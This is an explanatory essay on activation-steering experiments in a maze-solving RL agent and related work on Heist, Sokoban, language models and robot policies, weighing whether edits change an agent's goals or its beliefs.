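$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\sum_{s} b(s)\,U(p,s),$$

where $b(s)$ is the probability it gives to the world being in state $s$, and $U(p,s)$ is how much it values the result of plan $p$ in that state. An experimenter who can edit only $b$ has to find a false picture of the world in which moving the red balls is the best way for the agent to get what it already wants. The right falsehood depends on $U$, which the experimenter may not know, and it will probably differ from one room to the next. There may be no such falsehood at all. Editing $U$ would cover every room at once. The commenter thought it plausible that some agents contain a part that allows this sort of control, and would reserve the word "values" for that part, but noted that agents trained by reinforcement learning might not have one.

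The problem is hard to see in the maze because the agent does almost nothing with a cheese position except walk there. The network also has no memory, so the agent can't learn from reaching the false position and finding nothing, and the experimenter repeats the edit at every step anyway. An agent that remembered what it had seen could notice the mistake.

Turner agreed with the objection. He didn't think it very practical to "retarget the search" in an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The phrase comes from a 2022 proposal by John Wentworth to find the planning process inside an advanced AI and point it at a goal that people choose. Turner was more interested in the structure of learned motivations, which might help people design training that produces the goals they intend, and in new techniques for interpreting and steering networks.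 By the end of the exchange, the two disagreed about what to call channel 55 but agreed about how far editing it would scale.

### What the experiments favour

The belief interpretation makes more specific predictions about the cheese edits than the goal interpretation does, and its predictions mostly hold. An agent with a false belief about where the cheese is should treat the false position exactly as it treats real cheese, which means often ignoring it when it is far from the top-right corner. An agent whose goal was to reach that position would have no obvious reason to ignore it. When Mini and colleagues resampled the cheese-tracking channels from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. Clamping a single activation also works badly where the agent tends to ignore real cheese.

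The edited position and real cheese fail to attract the agent in very similar places, as the belief reading predicts. The goal reading could also account for these failures if every target attracts the agent less when it is away from the corner, but the similarity would then be a coincidence. Such a weakening is compatible with shard theory, under which the strength of a learned influence depends on context.

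The size of the edit is harder to interpret. By trial, the team settled on a large value, +5.5, for channel 55. A strong signal could be needed to outweigh the other ten channels, which still mark the real cheese. The activation could also encode the strength of attraction as well as a position.

The cheese vector fits the belief reading well, because in some mazes subtracting it has nearly the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding it doesn't make the agent any keener to reach the cheese. Turner explained the hope behind such vectors with an analogy in which a person's brain activity is recorded while they watch television at home, once with the smell of a donut and once without. Adding the difference to their brain activity at work makes them want to eat more donuts. But the recordings differ most directly in the smell, so the person at work may be smelling a donut that isn't there.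 They might well want one as a result, and from the outside this would look the same as an edited desire.

Turner acknowledged in a footnote that the analogy might not hold if the top-right vector doesn't make the network "want" the corner more. By "wants X" he meant only that something "contextually influences the policy to steer towards X", and he could imagine changing his mind about the description. An illusory open path explains the results for that vector somewhat better than a stronger desire for the corner does.

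Heist is harder to explain as the result of a false belief about location. With the uniform offset, the agent still finds its way to a key, so the offset changes which key it goes for. A different false belief could still explain this, because the agent may be acting as though it had already collected the blue key. Its goals would then be the same, but it would be wrong about its progress.

The regions that the Heist author set to zero are even harder to classify. According to *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the edit removes a signal that marks a region as "worth visiting". Such a signal would both describe a place and evaluate it, as one would expect if Amir and colleagues are right.

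### Where the target is, which target wins, and what can be a target

"Goal or belief" is too coarse a choice for this range of results. An edit could change where a target is, which of the agent's existing targets wins, or what counts as a target in the first place. The published activation edits achieve the first two:

| Edit | Where a target is | Which existing target wins |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping or resampling the cheese-tracking channels | The cheese's apparent position moves | Sometimes the false cheese, sometimes the corner |
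| Subtracting the cheese vector | No change | The corner, in most mazes |
| Adding the top-right vector | The corner target may move further up and right | The corner, more often |
| Adding an offset in Heist | No change | Usually green instead of blue at the best setting |
| Setting regions to zero in Heist | No change | Whatever is in the untouched arm |

No edit reported for the maze agent gave it a new kind of target. To make the mouse seek out dead ends using channel 55, for example, an experimenter would have to find a dead end in each maze and clamp the matching cell. The mouse may go there, but only the experimenter is using the idea of a dead end. If the network had acquired the goal of seeking dead ends, one edit would work in every maze without anyone finding them first.

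Clamping the same cell in every maze is the best candidate for a counterexample, because it could make the mouse head for, say, the middle of the picture, which training never rewarded. However, the edit works through channels that normally carry the cheese's position, and it tends to fail where real cheese fails to attract the mouse. The simplest description is therefore that the mouse treats the middle of the picture as the cheese's location. The Heist edits change which of four objects the agent pursues, and it already pursued each of them at some stage of the game.

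Editing an agent's weights hasn't clearly changed its goals any more than editing its activations has. In *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, the researcher fine-tuned copies of the Craftax agent on narrower rewards, such as one for killing cows, and then transplanted some of the altered weights into the original agent. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights (at most 1%) was enough for it to match each copy on that copy's task. But ordinary training had already rewarded most of these tasks, and the others were actions that help the agent get around. The researcher thinks the transplant may just strengthen existing heuristics, and saw no clear way to use it to install an arbitrary goal. Unlike activation edits, the method also requires training a copy for each goal.

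In their discussion, Mini and colleagues write that they "steered which goals the policy pursued". This wording is more accurate than the March announcement's, because it describes a choice among goals the network already had.

### Reading the belief while changing the pursuit

Separating the two readings requires a measure of the agent's beliefs that doesn't depend on where it goes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, built one for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid world as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict from the model's activations whether each square was a wall, open, the goal or the agent. Together, the predictions form a map of the grid as the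 model represents it. Only about 70% of the map's squares were correct, but on average it placed the goal within two squares of its true position.

They then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Many of the model's errors may therefore come from a wrong picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of those matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves. The model's moves also usually fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, which suggests that the probe misses some of what the model represents.

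The same method could be applied to the maze agent. An experimenter would train a probe to predict the cheese's position from a layer after the edited one, then clamp channel 55 and record the probe's output and the mouse's route. If the mouse went to the false position and the probe gave it too, the edit would have changed a belief. If the mouse went there but the probe still gave the true position, the edit would seem to have changed what the mouse pursued but not its belief.

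That second result would need careful checking. The real cheese is still in the picture and ten other channels still mark it, so a probe could read its true position from information that later layers carry but don't use. In the Craftax study, for example, probes predicted the agent's next goals accurately, but probes on the raw observation did just as well, so their accuracy wasn't evidence that the agent represented goals. Arghal and colleagues could decode the map from a single layer, but patching in activations from a grid where the goal or agent had been moved changed the model's choices only when they patched every layer at once. The experimenter would therefore also have to show that changing what the probe reads changes where the mouse goes.

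The maze network's value head, which estimates future reward from the same activations that determine the move, could help distinguish a changed goal from a changed belief. If the estimate falls as the clamped mouse walks away from the real cheese towards the false position, part of the network is still responding to the real cheese, and the edit has changed the mouse's pursuit more than its belief. A rising estimate would be less informative, because it could come from either a false belief or a new attraction. The March post mentions unpublished work by Ulisse Mini on how well the value and policy heads agree, which would be a natural place to start.

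A more decisive test would need a different agent. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour is perhaps that goals combine flexibly with knowledge about the world. Psychologists test for this by making an outcome no longer rewarding. If someone moves the water in a maze and a rat soon stops going to the old place, the rat was probably pursuing the water and not just following a habit. The maze agent can't show this flexibility with cheese, because cheese was always good in training and the network had only one use for the cheese's position.

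An experimenter could instead train an agent in mazes where the colour of the border shows whether the cheese earns a reward or a penalty, so that the agent has to use the cheese's position both to approach it and to avoid it. If clamping a cheese-tracking channel changed only the agent's belief about where the cheese is, the agent should approach the false position when the colour means a reward and avoid it when the colour means a penalty. If clamping made the position itself a goal, the agent should go there under either colour.

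## How much a small maze network shows about larger agents

Even a clear answer about what the edits change would apply only to one network with 3.5 million parameters and a simple task. In April 2023, a commenter on the team's third post argued that this network was too weak to show much about how smarter agents make decisions. The commenter thought an agent with a larger network, a different architecture and enough training might learn an explicit path-finding algorithm, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for computing shortest routes, and would then get the cheese more often, perhaps after a sudden jump in performance. The commenter also predicted that as agents improve, describing them as pursuing one goal becomes simpler and more accurate than describing them as a collection of shards, and that this happens at or below human-level ability.

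### Is the network too weak?

Turner replied that the network was "plenty strong" at its task, since it had trained until it reached the cheese in nearly every episode. The original project also trained a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer, which learned to reach the cheese every time. Ulisse Mini retrained networks of the original design, and they behaved much like the one the team studied.

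Turner concluded that the network was at least four times larger than the task required. This is probably an understatement. A convolution with a $k$ by $k$ window has

$$k^2\,c_{\text{in}}\,c_{\text{out}}$$

weights, where $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output channels. Dividing both by four leaves a sixteenth of the weights, so most of the convolutions were about sixteen times larger than they had to be.

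This is good evidence that the network had enough capacity for its training mazes, but it doesn't really answer the commenter, who was concerned about how a better learner would behave in other mazes. Turner gave no figures for where the smaller network went when the cheese was elsewhere, or for how many networks Mini retrained. Researchers who trained many agents on a maze with a yellow line in place of the cheese found that about one in 500 solved the task in an unusual way, so a few retrained networks can show what is typical but not how much the results can vary.

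Turner also thought that this architecture basically ruled out an explicit search, because "search is very awkward to represent in deep conv nets." He thought an agent made of shards could still be very good at acting on predicted consequences, but he doubted that agents run a clean search for whatever best satisfies the same single objective in every situation. He offered to bet on this, and thought that shards described even GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, better than a single objective did.

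### The DreamerV3 bet

The commenter proposed a test: train DreamerV3 on the same mazes, with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 region, then count how often it reaches cheese placed anywhere. DreamerV3 is an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, and its actor, the part that chooses moves, works from the state of that model. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data.

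The original agent reached the cheese in 69% of mazes with a decision square, according to the figure Turner and the commenter used. The commenter would have bet at even odds that DreamerV3 would exceed 90%, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 99%. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by a rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. They disagreed much less about editing. Turner expected the cheese vector to work again if the architecture stayed the same, and the commenter expected to find similar vectors in DreamerV3, perhaps in the state of its world model.

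The commenter also offered a small bounty to anyone who ran the experiment, but nobody seems to have published a result. A stronger learner would face the same ambiguity as the original one, because the training mazes contain little information about whether the cheese or the top right matters. *AnyGoal* (2026), a benchmark for world models, gives some reason to doubt that learning a world model solves this. It tests whether models can predict what happens when an agent pursues a new goal by combining familiar states and actions in new ways, which remains difficult for a diverse set of models. This is only indirect evidence about the bet, because the benchmark doesn't test which target an agent chooses.

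The commenter also predicted that a slight change to the training would produce a pure cheese-finder. For example, the cheese could appear in a 5 by 5 region at the bottom right as well as the one at the top right. Turner expected many slight changes to fail, and pointed out that even the 15 by 15 network sometimes went to the corner. But he thought there was a good chance that scattering the cheese over 25 fixed squares throughout the maze would produce something closer to an agent that seeks cheese everywhere.

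Later work mostly supports the commenter. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ordinary training produced agents that sought the cheese once about 10% of training levels had the cheese outside the corner. The competition between cheese and corner therefore depends heavily on a narrow set of training mazes. This limits what the network shows about larger agents more than its small size does. Another commenter similarly blamed the simplicity of the training task more than the number of parameters.

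### Why this network is easy to edit

The edited layer keeps the layout of the maze image, so an experimenter can calculate which activation to change to steer the mouse toward a chosen location. This doesn't work for most things people want to change in a language model, such as honesty, because the model's activations are arranged by position in the text and these traits don't correspond to a position. Robot policies also receive images, but recent edits to them change activations that correspond to steps of a planned movement rather than places in the scene.

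An experimenter can delete the cheese from a maze image without changing anything else, which gives two images that differ only in the cheese. Two texts that differ in honesty usually also differ in wording, length and topic, and any of these differences can end up in the activation vector.

The maze network has no memory, so each edit affects only one step. A language model reads its own earlier output, so steered text becomes part of the input for the next word. This could strengthen the edit's effect or lead the model to correct it. Many robot policies are closer to the maze network, since they predict a short series of movements from the current observation and the instruction.

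The maze network can do little search after its activations are edited, because only a fixed number of layers remain before it chooses a move. A language model that writes out its reasoning can do much more computation before it answers, and might reconsider a choice that an edit had pushed it toward. Nobody has measured how much this extra computation changes the effect of edits like the ones in the maze.

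One architectural difference should make language models easier to steer with activation vectors than the maze network. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A vector added to that total stays there unless later layers cancel it. The maze network has residual connections only within its blocks, and Turner was puzzled that simply adding vectors worked without a persistent residual stream.

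### What people expected beforehand

Predictions that readers registered before the results give some idea of how surprising the results were. One respondent to the questionnaire gave a 60% probability to the network having several goals that are active in different contexts, 10% to a single objective that it plans over, and 30% to something stranger. Mini and colleagues reported several context-dependent goals. The same respondent gave a 50% probability that some influences on the agent's decisions would be easy to read, for instance as a positive activation marking where the agent was trying to go, which almost describes channel 55.

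The respondent was less optimistic about control and gave a 60% probability that the team would find further training more promising than editing for changing how often the agent went to the cheese. Another respondent thought further training would obviously work, but that it was an open question whether editing could.

This respondent roughly expected the structure the team reported, but was more surprised by how easy the network was to edit. The forecasts are a weak test of shard theory, because several questions were about what the team would conclude. A forecaster could get these right by predicting how people who already favoured the theory would describe their results. The questions were also all about this one network, so even perfect forecasts would be little evidence about larger ones.

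### From cheese vectors to language models

Turner's post on the top-right vector proposed the algebraic value-editing conjecture with language models in mind. The conjecture is that adding vectors can deeply change a model without retraining. To make a language model nicer, for example, an experimenter would run it on prompts that lead to nice and not-nice completions, subtract the not-nice activations from the nice ones, and add the difference to the activations in later forward passes.

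Turner first gave a 60% probability that this would quickly remove or change influences such as a language model's "tendency to be nice". On 4 March 2023 he lowered it to 35%, for the same reason he had grown more doubtful about matching the CoinRun buzzsaw edit. Five days later he raised it to 65% after seeing more results and learning of related work. The post asked readers for their own forecasts before the team released its first results on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They could predict, for example, whether the team would find vectors for truth-telling, love, accepting death or speaking French.

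Part of the appeal was that vectors might combine. With $n$ vectors that don't interfere, each either included or left out, there are $2^n$ ways to configure a model. If each can be added or subtracted, weakly or strongly, or left out, there are

$$5^n$$

ways. Ten vectors would give 1,024 configurations in the first case and almost ten million in the second. The maze provides little support for this arithmetic. The team had two vectors, and each worked in only one direction, so they had at most a few useful settings.

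The maze results also count against another suggestion in the post. Turner imagined a person who is never inclined to be nice, but is slightly less opposed to it in one situation than in another. Turner suggested that adding the difference between the two brain states with a large coefficient might make the person want to be nice. In the maze, increasing the coefficient of the top-right vector above 1 added little, and at 20 the policy broke down, so a large multiple of a small difference isn't necessarily equivalent to a large difference.

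The more modest part of the conjecture soon proved right. In August 2023, Turner, Mini and five co-authors applied the method to language models, calling it activation addition. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) summarize early work by several groups as showing that steering vectors can control honesty, harmlessness and refusal without changing the weights. They also say that later studies dampened the initial optimism.

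Turner's later experience was similar. He and a colleague trained steering vectors for Google's Gemini 1.5 models, using optimization instead of simple subtraction. The vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by more than 10% while mostly preserving other abilities. But with the next version of the models, well-chosen prompts did better than before, the vectors didn't beat them, and the project ended. Beating prompts is a harder standard than any in the maze work, because nobody can tell the mouse in words to ignore the cheese.

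### When steering fails in language models

Most of the recent studies use contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference over many pairs of examples. If $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are a layer's activations for the wanted and unwanted answers to prompt $i$, the steering vector is

$$\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i^+-x_i^-\right).$$

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) evaluates this method on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about a model's behavior and personality. All seven ways of writing the prompts gave a positive effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between questions and was often the opposite of the desired one. By comparison, subtracting the cheese vector noticeably increased the probability of going to the cheese in only one of 100 mazes.

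Other steering methods have similar problems. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on up to 36 language models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, roughly 400 to 20,000 times as many as the maze network has. The results varied substantially between models, and earlier studies had mostly used only a handful.

Bhattarai and Alhanai looked for a way to predict when a vector will work. They used six language models and 38 datasets, and measured how fast the model's preference for the wanted answer rose as they increased the vector's strength. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

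$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where the denominator is the total variance within the wanted and unwanted groups. The ratio is high when the two groups are far apart and each is tightly clustered. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, which means that it accounts for a little under 60% of the variation.

To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behavior. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely $\mu$ matched that direction. Steering may therefore fail mostly because the averaged difference points in the wrong direction. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence from real models is correlational, and the tests used multiple-choice answers rather than free text.

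*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also attributes the failures to the directions of the activation differences. Steering works better when the differences for individual pairs point the same way as their average. Their sizes are fairly uniform in every dataset, so size can't explain much of the unreliability.

Applying this measure to the maze gives an odd result. Cheese in different parts of the picture changes different activations. Suppose that the cheese vectors for $n$ positions have equal lengths and don't overlap at all. The cosine similarity between each of them and their average is then

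$$\frac{1/n}{1/\sqrt{n}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n},$$

or 0.2 for 25 positions. By the standard that predicts success in language models, "cheese" would be a hard concept to steer. The cheese vector works because it comes from one pair of nearly identical pictures and the experimenter uses it where the cheese is in the same place. A vector for honesty has to work across prompts that have little else in common, which the maze experiments never required.

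### Robots that reach for the wrong object

Robot policies are a closer comparison than language models, because they also have to move towards one of several places. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) steered policies that move a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. These policies often reach for a familiar or nearby object instead of the one in the instruction, even when they can grasp either.

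The policies begin with random noise and turn it into a series of movements over several steps. At every step, the researchers added a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the activations:

$$h\leftarrow h+\sum_{k}\alpha_k b_k.$$

This has the same form as adding the top-right vector, but the vectors come from optimization instead of subtraction. Training favoured vectors whose effects were similar across scenes and different from one another. Gökmen and colleagues then measured how far each vector moved the gripper. If one moves it 3 cm to the left at strength 1 and the target is 6 cm to the left of where the gripper would otherwise go, the simpler version of the method uses strength 2. The better version adjusts all 64 strengths at once. Both discourage large strengths, the first with a cap and the second with a penalty.

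The table shows success rates in percent for the policy they studied most, π0.5, with the better version.

| Test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| 62 difficult simulated tasks | 5.3 | 20.6 |
| Objects in swapped positions | 26.6 | 45.6 |
| Changed goals | 26.0 | 52.1 |
| Changed appearance of objects | 86.5 | 73.2 |
| Reworded instructions | 96.4 | 84.1 |
| 120 other simulated tabletop tasks | 26.4 | 33.1 |
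| Real robot arm | 32 | 79 |

Steering helped when the policy would have gone to the wrong place and did harm when the policy was already doing well. The steering received the object's correct position in the simulations, so a bad target didn't cause the harm.

That information also gave steering an advantage, because the unsteered policy had to find the object without it. A simple controller that moved the gripper straight towards the target, then handed control back to the policy, succeeded in 16.7% of the 62 difficult tasks. So knowing where to go could account for about three quarters of the gain there. But on the four kinds of changed task in the middle of the table, this controller averaged 36.6%, compared with 58.9% for the unsteered policy and 63.8% with steering. Steering evidently preserves more of the policy's skill than moving the arm directly does. Its effect also depends on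 which vectors are used, since random vectors of the same length left success on the difficult tasks at 4.9%.

Gökmen and colleagues argue that steering can only choose among movements the policy already has. If $p(a)$ is the probability density of movement $a$ without steering, then with strengths $\alpha$ it becomes

$$p_\alpha(a)=p(a)\,f_\alpha(a),$$

where $f_\alpha(a)$ is finite, so a movement with zero probability keeps zero probability. The formula excludes less than it seems to. A smooth flow that starts from Gaussian noise gives every movement some probability, however small, just as the maze network gives some probability to every move. The practical version of the claim is more useful: steering can redirect a skill such as grasping, but it doesn't teach the policy a new one. The maze edits fit this description, since the mouse already knew how to follow corridors.

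*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines robot policies trained further with PPO, the algorithm used to train the maze agent. Much of the improvement came from a component that scales, shifts and gates the activations in the same way regardless of the camera image or instruction. When the researchers kept the changes to this component and undid the rest, one policy, π0.5, succeeded in 87.5% of trials on one benchmark, compared with 89.1% for the fully trained policy and 42.2% before the PPO training. In another policy, GR00T N1.5, keeping only this component's changes preserved much less of the gain.

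The shift is a fixed vector added to the activations, much like the custom bias that the cheese vector provides. In these policies, reinforcement learning seems to produce changes roughly like those the maze team made by hand. Pushing the activations further along the shift directions improved the trained policies by another 2 to 4 percentage points on five benchmarks, while random directions helped by at most half a point. In this edit, Oh and colleagues moved the activations only when they differed from those typical of successful runs, and no further than necessary. The gains are small, and they come from better performance on the same task rather than pursuit of a different goal.

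### A smaller network that plans

The Sokoban agent is more relevant to the dispute about search. It plans, even though it has only about 1.3 million parameters, little more than a third as many as the maze agent. For each move, its recurrent layers perform nine sequential layers of computation, compared with fifteen convolutions in the maze network, but they reuse the same weights and carry their results over to the next move. The maze network's failure to search therefore isn't due to its size. The difference more likely comes from the Sokoban agent's recurrent architecture and from its game, in which a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

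Taufeeque and colleagues describe how the agent builds a plan. Some filters mark the first few squares of possible paths next to the boxes and the targets. Others extend these paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. When a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

The agent relies heavily on the channels that store these paths. Erasing what 59 of them had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the share by 41.3%. The researchers also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

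Researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to edit the agent's weights. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, where paths are short. When they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, longer paths stayed stable and the agent solved a 40 by 40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. This supports the commenter's expectation that other architectures can learn to search. It is also consistent with Turner's reply, since Turner ruled out search only if the architecture stayed much the same. But the agent optimizes its reward imperfectly. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, yet the path channels don't represent a path's length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects to the target first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take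 the longer one.

It is less clear whether agents like this have channels that a researcher can use to move a goal. The Sokoban network has eight channels that mostly mark the positions of targets, boxes or the player, but the published edits change the planned path or the next move, not the apparent position of a target. In Heist, according to *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the network reuses the same channels for different targets. The robot experiments need a person or another model to supply the target. A vector that makes a language model refuse more often may not correspond to any goal. Adding vectors to activations works to some degree in all these larger systems, but none of the experiments found a counterpart to channel 55. The Sokoban agent is the most promising place to look, because its layers keep the layout of the board. An experimenter could mark an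 empty square in its target channels and see whether the agent plans a route for a box to that square.
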